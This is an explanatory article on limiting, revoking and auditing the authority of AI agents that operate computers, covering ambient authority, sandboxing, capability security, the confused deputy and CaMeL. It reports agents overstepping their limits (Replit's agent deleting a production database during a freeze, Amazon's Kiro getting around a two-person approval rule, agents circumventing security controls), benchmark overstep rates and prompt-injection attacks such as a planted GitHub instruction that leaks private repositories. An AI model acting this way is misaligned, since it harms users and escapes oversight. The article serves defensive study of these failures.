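# How much authority to give AI agents that operate your computer, and how to limit, revoke and audit it

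## What authority does a computer-use agent have once it is switched on?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a desktop or browser as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. People use these agents to fill in forms, sort files, prepare expense reports and operate old programs that other software can't control any other way. The agent often runs on its user's own machine, already signed in to the user's accounts, so it can do far more than anyone has asked it to do. The user must decide how much of that power to give it, and how to limit, withdraw and check its use. Earlier forms of delegation raised the same problem. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1960s as capability security, in which a program can use only what someone has given it access to. Web engineers built access tokens to address it. The law has the power of attorney, which lets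 one person act on behalf of another (the principal), whether in all their affairs or in a single house sale.

### From screenshot to click

Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes the agent's basic operation as a loop. A program on the user's side sends the model the task and a screenshot, and the model returns a suggested action. In Google's sample, the task is to find a flight from San Francisco to Hawaii, and the model suggests a click at x = 450, y = 120, with a note that the click is meant for the search box. The coordinates are based on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, whatever the size of the screen, so the program converts them to pixels. In a window 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the click lands 648 pixels across and 108 down. The program clicks, takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model. The loop runs until the task is finished or something stops it.

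The model only proposes actions, and an ordinary program running under someone's account carries them out. The program can generally do anything that account is permitted to do. It receives a click on "Delete" in the same form as a click on a search box, as a pair of coordinates.

Some agents use more than pictures of the screen. MacStories' *OpenAI's New Codex App Has the Best 'Computer Use' Feature* explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a macOS accessibility feature. Such features let screen readers and similar aids find the buttons and text in an app, and an agent can use them in the same way.

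By December 2026, several of the largest AI and software companies offer agents that can operate a computer. Google added computer use to its Gemini app for Mac on November 19 (Friedman, 2026, *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*). GitHub (2026) put it into public preview in its Copilot assistant on October 1, for macOS and Windows. Anthropic's Claude has it in beta on the same two systems. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first tries a connector (a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack), then a browser, and uses the screen only as a last resort. OpenAI's Codex can keep working in a Mac's apps while the machine is locked and its owner is out, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026). In November, OpenAI also introduced computer-use agents for healthcare software in *More ways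 to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*.

OpenAI closed its Atlas browser in July 2026 and moved some of its agent features to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Google Chrome extension, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) reported. For people who already use Chrome, the extension puts the agent in the same browser they use for their accounts.

### Authority that comes with the account

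Security researchers use the term ambient authority for power that a program has because of the account or session it runs in, without anyone granting it for the task. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026), a paper on safer workspaces for agents, treats ambient authority as a central problem of computer use. It notes that a typical desktop holds browser cookies, personal files, keys for logging in to remote servers, and access to an employer's internal services. An agent that takes over the desktop can often use all of these.

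The browser is probably the agent's largest source of authority. A session is a signed-in state on a website, normally held in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends to the site with each request. During a session, anyone or anything using that browser has the user's full rights on the site, usually without re-entering the password.

An access token is a credential, usually temporary, that lets software use a service within stated limits. A scheduling app might hold a token that only lets it read a calendar, whereas a logged-in session on the same account gives access to the calendar, the mail and the settings page.

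Open tabs and saved passwords extend an agent's reach further. A browser that fills in passwords automatically may also do so for an agent, and a signed-in mailbox receives the password-reset links for many other accounts. One-time sign-in codes, which are supposed to stop somebody who has only the password, may be on the screen too. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Autonomy Test as Gemini Gains Mac Control* that Google warns in its own documentation that Gemini can read them.

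The operating system also controls some rights. OpenAI's *Computer Use* explains that Codex needs two of them on a Mac, Screen Recording to see and Accessibility to click and type. These are not ambient in the strictest sense, because the user has to agree. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* says that the user sees an alert and must then specifically grant the app access. But the user grants that access to the app, and it continues after the task that prompted it ends.

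An agent's authority can also be very broad. Apple says a single switch in macOS 27.2, "Device Control and Data Access", lets an app send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app (Hackett, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*). Apple is splitting that switch in version 27.3, which was still in beta in early December, and the beta also lets apps request access to specific sensitive folders instead of the whole disk (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*).

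Even an agent that only looks at the screen discloses information, because its screenshots capture whatever is visible. That can include a message from a friend who never agreed to show it to an AI company's model. Anthropic advises users to close sensitive files and apps before they start.

### Able, permitted, authorized

People discussing what an agent "can" do tend to conflate what it is able to do, what the system permits, and what the user has authorized.

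Suppose a user asks an agent to rename the invoices in a folder. The agent is also able to delete them, since "Delete" is in the same menu as "Rename", and the operating system permits it because the files belong to the account the agent is working in. But the user authorized only renaming, and neither the agent's ability to delete the files nor the system's permission changes that. If the agent deletes the invoices, it commits what the following sections call overreach, which is an action that the system allowed but the principal had not authorized.

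A user can also authorize something the agent isn't permitted or able to do. For example, a user may tell Codex to install a program that needs an administrator's password, but OpenAI does not let Codex authenticate as an administrator or approve macOS security prompts, so the action is authorized but not permitted. Or the user may authorize a long chain of steps across several apps, with every permission in place, and the agent may fail to complete it.

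Several separate decisions determine what an agent is permitted to do. OpenAI distinguishes the macOS permissions that let Codex see and operate apps at all from the approvals within Codex that determine which apps it may use. Websites also apply their own rules, and may well treat the agent's clicks as the user's. Even with these controls, an agent can sometimes open an app it isn't allowed to use. In Anthropic's example, a user has allowed Claude to use the mail app but not Chrome. If Claude clicks a link in an email, the link may still open in Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it cannot stop the link from opening.

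Training can make an agent less likely to take an action, but the agent still has the power to take it. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid trading stocks and entering sensitive data, but tells users not to treat that training as a substitute for blocking access to sensitive apps. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, a blog post from December 2025, argues that if a user wants an agent to draft an email but not send it, the best way to enforce that is to withhold the ability to send. A mail program's ordinary window doesn't allow this, because an agent that can click in the window can also click "Send".

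### How much of it does a task need?

The usual standard for judging a program's authority is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error.

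Huang and colleagues measured how far an ordinary desktop is from that standard. Using OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in browsers, office programs, media players and coding tools, they compared the files and system calls available on an unrestricted machine with those that a person and an agent, Agent S3, used on the same tasks. System calls are the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system, such as to open a file or start a network connection. The unrestricted machine exposed more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. Across a variety of tasks, the person and the agent each used about a quarter of the system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files.

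So most of the authority went unused, by the person as much as by the agent. This reflects the assumption behind desktop design that whoever is at the keyboard owns what is on the disk.

The count is a crude measure of danger, though, because an unused font file and an unused key to the company's servers each count as one. It also barely reflects authority on websites. Reading one email and emptying the whole mailbox can involve much the same system calls, since the difference is in the requests the browser sends to the mail service. An agent limited to exactly the files and calls its task needs could still have access to the user's entire mail account through one session. Some tasks' needs are also hard to list beforehand. Huang and colleagues found that changing system settings and installing software required irregular and sometimes privileged access across the disk, and they set those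 tasks aside for separate rules.

That difficulty is greater with agents than with ordinary apps. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can settle its permissions in advance, but an agent's task isn't known until the user describes it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to post a comment saying the job is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Under least privilege, the agent could open that page and write in the comment box, but could not reach anything else in GitLab or the browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs permission to read but not to write. The right set of privileges has changed within a minute, and nobody has written down either set.

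By then the agent has also read whatever other people posted under the issue, which could include a prompt injection. This is text that an attacker places in a page, message or file and that the agent obeys as if its user had written it. The attacker needs no access to the user's machine. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* explains that it can be enough to share the malicious content and wait for the user to bring it to the AI tool.

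Filtering out every instruction from a page would not be a clean solution. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent may properly change course because of something it reads. For instance, an agent summarizing issue 745 may find that the issue depends on another one and that a useful summary has to cover both. The agent's authority limits what an injected instruction can achieve. Anthropic similarly says in its safety advice for Cowork that when something goes wrong, the impact depends almost entirely on what Claude can read and see and on what it is allowed to do.

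### Four places to run an agent

Both of those depend a good deal on where the agent runs. There are four usual choices.

The most convenient option is the user's own browser profile, which stores one person's cookies, saved passwords, history and bookmarks. It needs no setup because the user is already signed in to their accounts, but this also means the agent can use every account with a live session, including the user's bank as well as their grocer.

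A separate profile in the same browser starts empty. The agent has only the sessions that the user opens there, so someone who wants help with a grocery order can sign in to the grocer without signing in to the bank. This works well for an agent confined to the browser but protects much less against one that also controls the desktop, because both profiles sit in the same operating-system account. That agent may be able to open a window in the other profile, and the user's documents are as exposed as before.

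An agent can run in its own operating-system account, separated from the user's by the same barrier that separates two people who share a computer. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* recommends this because people rarely share their full privileges even with humans they trust. The agent would get its own home folder and no administrator rights, and the user would open other folders to it only when a task required them. Windows 11 has something similar. Mills (2026), in *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access*, reports that agents there run in an isolated "Agent Workspace" and that each needs the user's consent to access six personal folders, although the user has to open all six or none. Whatever the user shares remains exposed, as do any files readable by every account on the machine, the local network unless someone restricts it, and the operating system,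 which both accounts share.

A virtual machine isolates the agent most. It is a complete simulated computer with its own operating system and disk, and it can run on the user's hardware or in a data centre. Google advises developers to run agents in one, or in a container, a lighter enclosure that shares the core of the host's operating system. Microsoft now lets customers give an agent its own Cloud PC, as Hale (2026) reports in *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities*. A disastrous command there ruins a disk that the user can throw away. The drawback is that the agent starts without the files and open programs that made it useful. The user has to bring them in, which means moving them to somebody else's computer if the machine is in the cloud.

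Some products work in more than one of these places. Code that Claude writes in Cowork runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, but Claude reaches local files and the user's browser through the desktop app. When Claude works through the screen, no sandbox separates it from the user's applications.

A virtual machine also protects only what is outside it. If the user signs in to a mailbox inside the machine, the agent has the same access to that mailbox as it would on the user's own desktop. Restoring an earlier snapshot brings back deleted files but cannot unsend an email. Huang and colleagues built a system to undo an agent's changes to a whole workspace, but it does not cover emails or online payments, and they suggest that such actions wait for explicit approval.

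## How often do agents go beyond what they were told to do?

Authority that an agent doesn't need causes damage only if the agent uses it, which can happen in three ways. The agent may misread the task. For example, a user asks it to delete the old invoices, meaning those from before 2020, and it deletes everything older than a month. It may also do more than a clear request covers, as when a user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete and the agent deletes some. Something similar happened to one user's inbox in February 2026. Finally, the agent may follow instructions that someone else has planted in a page or message it reads, which is called prompt injection.

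When people say an agent "knowingly" exceeded a clear request, as they often do, the word can simply mean that the limit was in the text the model was working from and the agent acted against it anyway. It need not imply awareness. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes, then reported that it had done so without permission. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a study of 695 documented incidents. The paper also describes a case at Amazon, where the company's agent Kiro was supposed to repair a bug and had the same high-level permissions as the engineer it worked for. Kiro got around a rule that two people must approve any change to live systems, and one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours.

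Other cases are harder to classify, so anyone counting oversteps first has to decide what counts as one. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to look through a program's dependencies and find out why a dialog box had an unwanted scrollbar. Willison left the computer for a few minutes and came back to see the agent opening windows in Firefox and then Safari, although nobody had told it to use a browser. Some users would call this initiative, since the task was to find the bug, but others would strongly object because of what else is open in their browser.

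### A benchmark with the boundary written down

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, did this with AuthorizationBench, a set of test tasks that each come with an "authorization contract". The contract contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions that fall outside the authorization. A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion, and it oversteps if it includes at least one action on the list. The two verdicts are independent. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and lets it consult a programmers' forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but it oversteps along the way by posting sensitive code in a reply from the user's account.

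The researchers began with 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond an instruction, drawn from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents and earlier research. They turned each case into a task for an agent in a simulated environment. Then they made variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure, one at a time, which brought the total to 286 tasks.

Pressure here means anything in the situation that pushes the agent towards the forbidden action. It may be a vague instruction, an expired order still in the agent's memory, an urgent item next to the ones it should handle, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The researchers distinguish 14 kinds. Two are malicious: text that directly commands the action, and a forged policy or approval that makes it look authorized.

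The researchers tested four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses, the programs that supply a model's tools and run its loop. They ran all 286 tasks in every combination, for a total of 6,864 runs. A simulated user replied when the agent contacted it and refused anything on the forbidden list, but never volunteered a warning. Another model judged the logs. A person labelled 100 of the runs without seeing that model's verdicts, and the two agreed on whether the agent had overstepped in 97 of them.

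### About one run in five

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and harness, and both extremes were in OpenAI's harness.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstepped, all tasks | 15.4% | 17.9% | 19.6% | 23.7% |
| Overstepped, benign pressure (paired tasks) | 18.4% | 25.1% | 21.6% | 28.7% |
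| Overstepped, malicious injection (paired tasks) | 11.7% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 24.9% |
| Asked the user before finishing | 43.2% | 45.6% | 8.3% | 30.0% |

Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an overstep, nearly the same share as among all runs, so completing the task was no sign that an agent had behaved well. Some agents overstepped and still failed. While looking for a quarterly target figure in its workspace, Gemini searched the home directory outside that workspace and read a private finance file there, then ran out of steps.

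More reasoning made almost no difference on average. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But the effect varied by model. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Turning up the effort setting may therefore make some agents more likely to overstep.

Across 87 pairs of tasks that matched in most respects other than the type of pressure, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under benign pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection. A plausible reason is that developers train models to recognize attacks, and a vague instruction or a tedious procedure doesn't look like one. The injections were also fixed text, whereas a real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and write a better one.

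Agents also did not reliably avoid the forbidden action when it would do direct harm. In 91 other pairs, they took it 17.9% of the time when it would do such harm and 20.8% of the time when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This correlation remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task. Asking may keep agents within bounds, or agents may ask more in situations where they would have behaved well anyway. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, since it always replied and never approved a forbidden action. In 68.4% of the 313 overstepping runs in which the agent asked the user anything, it asked its first question only after it had already overstepped.

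Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. In 24.3% of the combinations of agent and task, the agent overstepped in at least one of the three runs. If oversteps occurred at random in 19.2% of runs, that would happen in about 47% of combinations, so the same agents seem to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. This is mildly good news for someone who repeats one routine task, but it doesn't help someone who gives an agent a new task.

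The 19.2% figure is not an everyday rate, because the tasks are based on known failures and each includes something that pushes the agent to overstep, which much of what people ask of an agent does not. The sandbox deliberately blocked nothing, because the researchers wanted to see what agents do when only the instruction limits them. Other features of the test may make the figure too low. The judge looked only for the actions on each list, and runs were limited to five minutes and 35 turns, so the test could not capture problems that develop over days. The researchers also did not test browser-native agents, which click through a user's own signed-in browser and might do better or worse.

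### Reaching for the stronger tool

An agent can also use more authority than it needs while staying on task. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 544 scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher, and any of the six could do the job alone. For example, an agent answering a question about a user's calendar might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that searches the whole workspace, including emails and files. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool while it still had a lower-privilege one to try.

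Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. All of these models have newer successors, so the spread between models is probably a better guide to today's agents than any single rate.

GPT-5.2 usually turned to a stronger tool only after weaker ones had failed. The researchers made the weaker tools fail at first with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that had nothing to do with permissions. In 5 scenarios GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool, in 13 it switched to one after a single weaker tool had failed, and in 35 it switched after two had failed.

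In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models, with a short label on every tool showing how powerful it was. One task was to change an employee's manager in a company's records. The ordinary tool, which goes through the personnel system with its checks and notifications, was labeled "write, cost 3/10". A tool that uses master credentials to change the record in every company directory was labeled "administer, cost 9/10".

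The privilege labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate in that case. Labels in the same format that gave only a response time did not have this effect, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege. But on most models, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a stronger tool until every weaker one had failed once, even though retrying any of them would have worked. Labels worked better when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. Even in the configuration where this combination did best, agents finished only 51.1% of scenarios without a stronger tool, up from 18.8%. The researchers recommend using labels alongside enforced limits, not instead of them.

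### What users report

Laboratory scenarios do not show what happens when people use their own agents. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for accounts of agents carrying out a task in a way the user did not expect. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories.

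In 7.5% of the failures, the agent acted on things outside the task. In another 4.2%, it took a consequential step without asking, and in 1.3% it got around a security control. Users more often complained that the agent had ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%) or departed from the expected course, such as a plan they had approved (11.5%). The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. In only 1.2% of the failures, the agent asked for permission too often.

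These figures are shares of complaints, not rates per task. The communities lean heavily towards programmers, and people post about what annoys them. Mittal and colleagues therefore showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five categories. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it. Five of the 17 people who rated circumventing security controls had experienced it, and one of the 14 who rated exposing private information had experienced that.

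The last two numbers may be low partly because users don't see this behavior happen. Participants judged the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, while flattery, which most of them had experienced, is visible on the screen. A user who has never caught an agent overstepping therefore has little evidence about whether it does.

### How often does hijacking succeed?

Developers publish their own prompt injection figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a success rate of zero for attacks on a browser agent across 129 test scenarios, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

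In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it covers, though Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews Anthropic's later card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Progress has been fast. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had broken through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. The drop from 17.8% to zero in the later browser tests is not a like-for-like comparison, because the tests are different. The February figures do show that an attack's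 chance of success depends heavily on where the agent works and how often the attacker can try.

Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero out of 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. They are not a random sample, because attackers look for whatever the developer did not think of. The result also covers only one model, running in Anthropic's own software. In AuthorizationBench, Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped in 17.2% of the paired runs with a malicious injection. Those runs used other harnesses as well as Anthropic's, and the attacks included forged approvals.

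Users of other companies' agents have less information about the risk of prompt injection. VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents in June and found that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 against injection only in connectors, using known attacks, and that Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes more information. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for attacks typed directly into the chat and a higher one for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach a browser agent. OpenAI has called prompt injection an open challenge for agent security.

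### What a narrower grant can stop

A grant limits an agent's actions regardless of the reason for them, so it can stop an overstep only if the wrong action needs authority that the right one doesn't. By that test, a narrower grant can stop most cases of an agent doing more than a clear request covers. When an agent misreads a request, a narrower grant mostly just reduces the harm. Whether it can stop a hijacked agent from overstepping depends on the task.

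When an agent exceeds a clear request, it usually uses access that the task did not need. Reading a forum does not require permission to post there, and fixing a bug did not require Kiro to have an engineer's full access. In Yang and colleagues' scenarios, removing the three stronger tools would have prevented every over-privileged choice, and the agent could still have done every task. However, the limit has to cover every route to an action. Willison's agent had no browser tool, but it opened Safari with a typed command.

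Misreading is different because the agent oversteps while using authority it needs for the task. In one AuthorizationBench task, a performer asks the agent to send the dates of some shows to the person who handles bookings. One agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human reviewer considered this an overstep, but the judging model did not. Ordinary permission settings could not have blocked this email while allowing one with only the dates, since both require reading the show records and sending a message. Narrower permissions could have blocked access to the unreleased recordings and guest lists in the same account, so that a worse misreading could not have disclosed them.

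An injection gives the attacker only the authority the agent holds. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) discusses an attack in which an instruction planted in a public GitHub code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. An agent summarizing the open issues in one repository needs to read only that repository. An access token limited to that repository would have prevented the attack.

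Other tasks require giving an agent everything an attacker needs. To read and answer a user's mail, an agent must have access to private messages, read text from strangers and be able to send messages out. Limiting which messages it can read and whom it can write to reduces the loss from an attack but doesn't make one impossible.

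## How do capabilities keep a program to its task?

An agent that runs in its user's account starts with all of the account's authority, and somebody then has to work out what to take away. Under capability security, a program starts with no authority and can use a resource, such as a file, only if someone gives it a capability for that resource. *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004) defines a capability as an object's name paired with a set of access rights, and traces the term to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. A program can't forge a capability, and it can use the resource only in the ways those rights allow.

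### One table, two ways to read it

Butler Lampson's access matrix, from 1971, is a table showing who may do what on a computer. Each row is a subject, meaning a user or a running program, and each column is a resource. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, give an example with three users and three files:

| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
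| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

A column of the table is an access control list. The list for /etc/motd lets Bob and Carol read it. Unix and Windows attach permissions to files in roughly this form. A row is a list of capabilities, which a capability system keeps with the subject. Alice's row lets her read /etc/passwd and write to /u/markm/foo.

The rows and columns contain the same information, but Miller and colleagues point out that the table is a snapshot, and that the two kinds of system differ in how programs refer to files and how permissions change. They call the common conclusion that the systems are equivalent the Equivalence Myth. Under access lists, a program names a file, which gives it no access by itself, and the operating system checks whether the program's user is on the list. Under capabilities, a program can refer to a file only by using a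 capability for it, so every reference includes a right to access the file.

The systems also differ in what counts as a subject. An access list has to name its subjects, and the names are hard to keep current when subjects constantly appear and disappear. So in practice the subjects are user accounts, and every program a person runs gets that person's whole row. This is why an agent on an ordinary desktop can open its user's tax returns. A capability system can treat each running program as a separate subject, with a row containing only what it needs. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved formally in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and object capabilities, the kind Miller and colleagues defend, are fundamentally different.

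### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities is a story from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. That directory also contained the company's billing file.

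A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in the file's directory, so the operating system allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission for the directory. It was supposed to use the user's authority for debugging output and its own for statistics, but it could not indicate to the operating system which one it was using.

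The obvious fixes did not work well. The compiler could not reject file names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could have rejected the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The engineers then added a way for a program to specify which of its two authorities it was using. That would have stopped this attack, but some programs soon needed more than two, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, he needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

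With capabilities, the user must give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without a capability for the billing file cannot pass one on, so the attack fails without the compiler checking anything. The compiler keeps a separate capability for the statistics file and uses it only for statistics. Unix programs can do something similar. In University of Texas lecture slides also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file itself and passes the open file to the compiler.

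### An agent that reads strangers' text

An agent reading a web page while signed in to its user's mail is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with the user's authority, but the page can name the recipient and the document to attach. If the agent follows the page's instructions, the mail service receives an ordinary request from the user's session and sends the document. The attacker never had access to the mailbox, just as the Tymshare user never had access to the billing file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem.

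Agents also tend to lack a reliable way to keep trusted and untrusted text apart. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studied four widely used open-source agents, including OpenClaw, and found that all four put both kinds of text into the same context, the text the model works from.

Miller and colleagues note that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confusion but doesn't guarantee it, because the program still has to use each capability for its intended purpose. A compiler's programmers can ensure that when they write the code. This is harder to ensure for an agent, because a language model chooses its next action from everything in its context, and a hostile page may get it to misuse a capability that the user properly gave it. Giving the agent fewer capabilities limits the damage, but to prevent misuse of the rest,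 something outside the model has to keep track of what each one is for.

### Passing on less than one holds

When a program needs help from another program, it can pass on a weaker version of its own authority. This is called attenuation. Suppose a program can read and write a folder and needs a helper to search it. The program can create an intermediary that forwards requests to read and refuses requests to write, then give the helper a capability for the intermediary. The helper never gets a capability for the folder itself, so if it brings in a third program, it can pass on at most permission to read the folder. The first program can also build in a way to switch the intermediary off later.

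No program can forge a capability or pass on one it doesn't have. The first program can therefore give the helper some or all of its own access to the folder, but no more, and the same limit applies when the helper passes access on. If a computer-use agent worked this way, a subagent could never get more access to the user's files than the agent had.

The rule limits each delegation separately, so a program can still combine permissions from several sources. One program might give a helper permission to read salaries, and another might give it permission to send email. Neither program has passed on more than it had, but the helper can now email the salaries to a stranger.

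### Can capabilities be contained?

Critics have long objected that capabilities spread out of control, since anyone who has one can pass it on. W. E. Boebert made the most influential version of this argument in 1984. In his example, a system has two levels of secrecy. Bob, at the upper level, may read a file at the lower level but may not write to it, so that he can't leak secrets downwards. Alice, at the lower level, may write to the file, and she stores her write capability in it. Bob reads the capability from the file and can then use it to copy secrets there.

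Miller and colleagues accept the reasoning but reply that it assumes programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. Nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so Bob could read the file's text but could not get a working capability from it. In the object-capability systems they defend, Alice also cannot give Bob anything unless she already has a capability to reach him. They concede that Boebert's attack works where a capability is a string of bits that anyone can copy, although some designers have found ways around the problem even in those systems.

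The giver can take a capability back by handing over an intermediary and later disabling it. This answers the other standard objection, that capabilities can't be revoked. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that earlier researchers "proved" both limits because they looked only at who held access to what. That analysis misses what an intermediary does with the requests it receives.

Jerry Leichter complained that the paper "cheats a bit" by meeting each objection with an extension to the model (quoted in Frantz 2015, a mailing-list post titled *Capability Myths Demolished*). But the extensions were not new. David Redell described the revocable intermediary in 1974, and the KeyKOS operating system had confined programs by the 1980s. Leichter's complaint is still a useful warning that the protections of a "capability" system depend on which version of the model it implements.

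An agent could leak information even if its capabilities were well contained. An agent that cannot give away its access to a mailbox can still copy the messages and send them to anyone it can contact. Much recent work on agents therefore tries to control where data goes as well as which tools the agent has.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates deciding what to do from reading what strangers have written. It is meant for agents that call tools, which are functions with names and defined inputs, such as one that sends an email. Suppose a user asks for a summary of Tuesday's meeting notes to go to Dana. A "privileged" model sees only this request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. Simplified, it might look like this:

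```
notes = search_drive("Tuesday meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these notes", notes)
send_email(to="Dana", body=summary)
```

An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs these lines. It stores the notes without showing them to the privileged model. In the second line, it passes them to a "quarantined" model, which can read them but has no tools. If an attacker has hidden an instruction in the notes to forward the whole drive, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only return a bad summary. No line of the program forwards the drive, and nothing in the notes can add one. *SPA* (2026), a later plan-first design, also makes the quarantined model answer in a fixed format, which further limits what an attacker can make it return.

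A fixed plan doesn't help if the attacker can corrupt the data that a legitimate step uses. For example, if the user asks the agent to send the summary to whoever missed the meeting, the agent takes the address from the notes, where an attacker could have changed it. CaMeL therefore labels every value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL mathematically, gives the example of a recipient's address that comes from an untrusted email and keeps its "untrusted" label even after the quarantined model extracts it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't authorized to read it.

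The CaMeL paper calls these labels capabilities, but it uses the term loosely. Hardy's capability let the compiler write to a file, whereas a label gives no access and only restricts where a value may go.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks while reading text with planted injections. Task performance stayed comparable. But CaMeL's interpreter may be a weak point. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that its restricted form of Python has features that make it hard to prove where information can flow, and that a small language designed for security would be safer.

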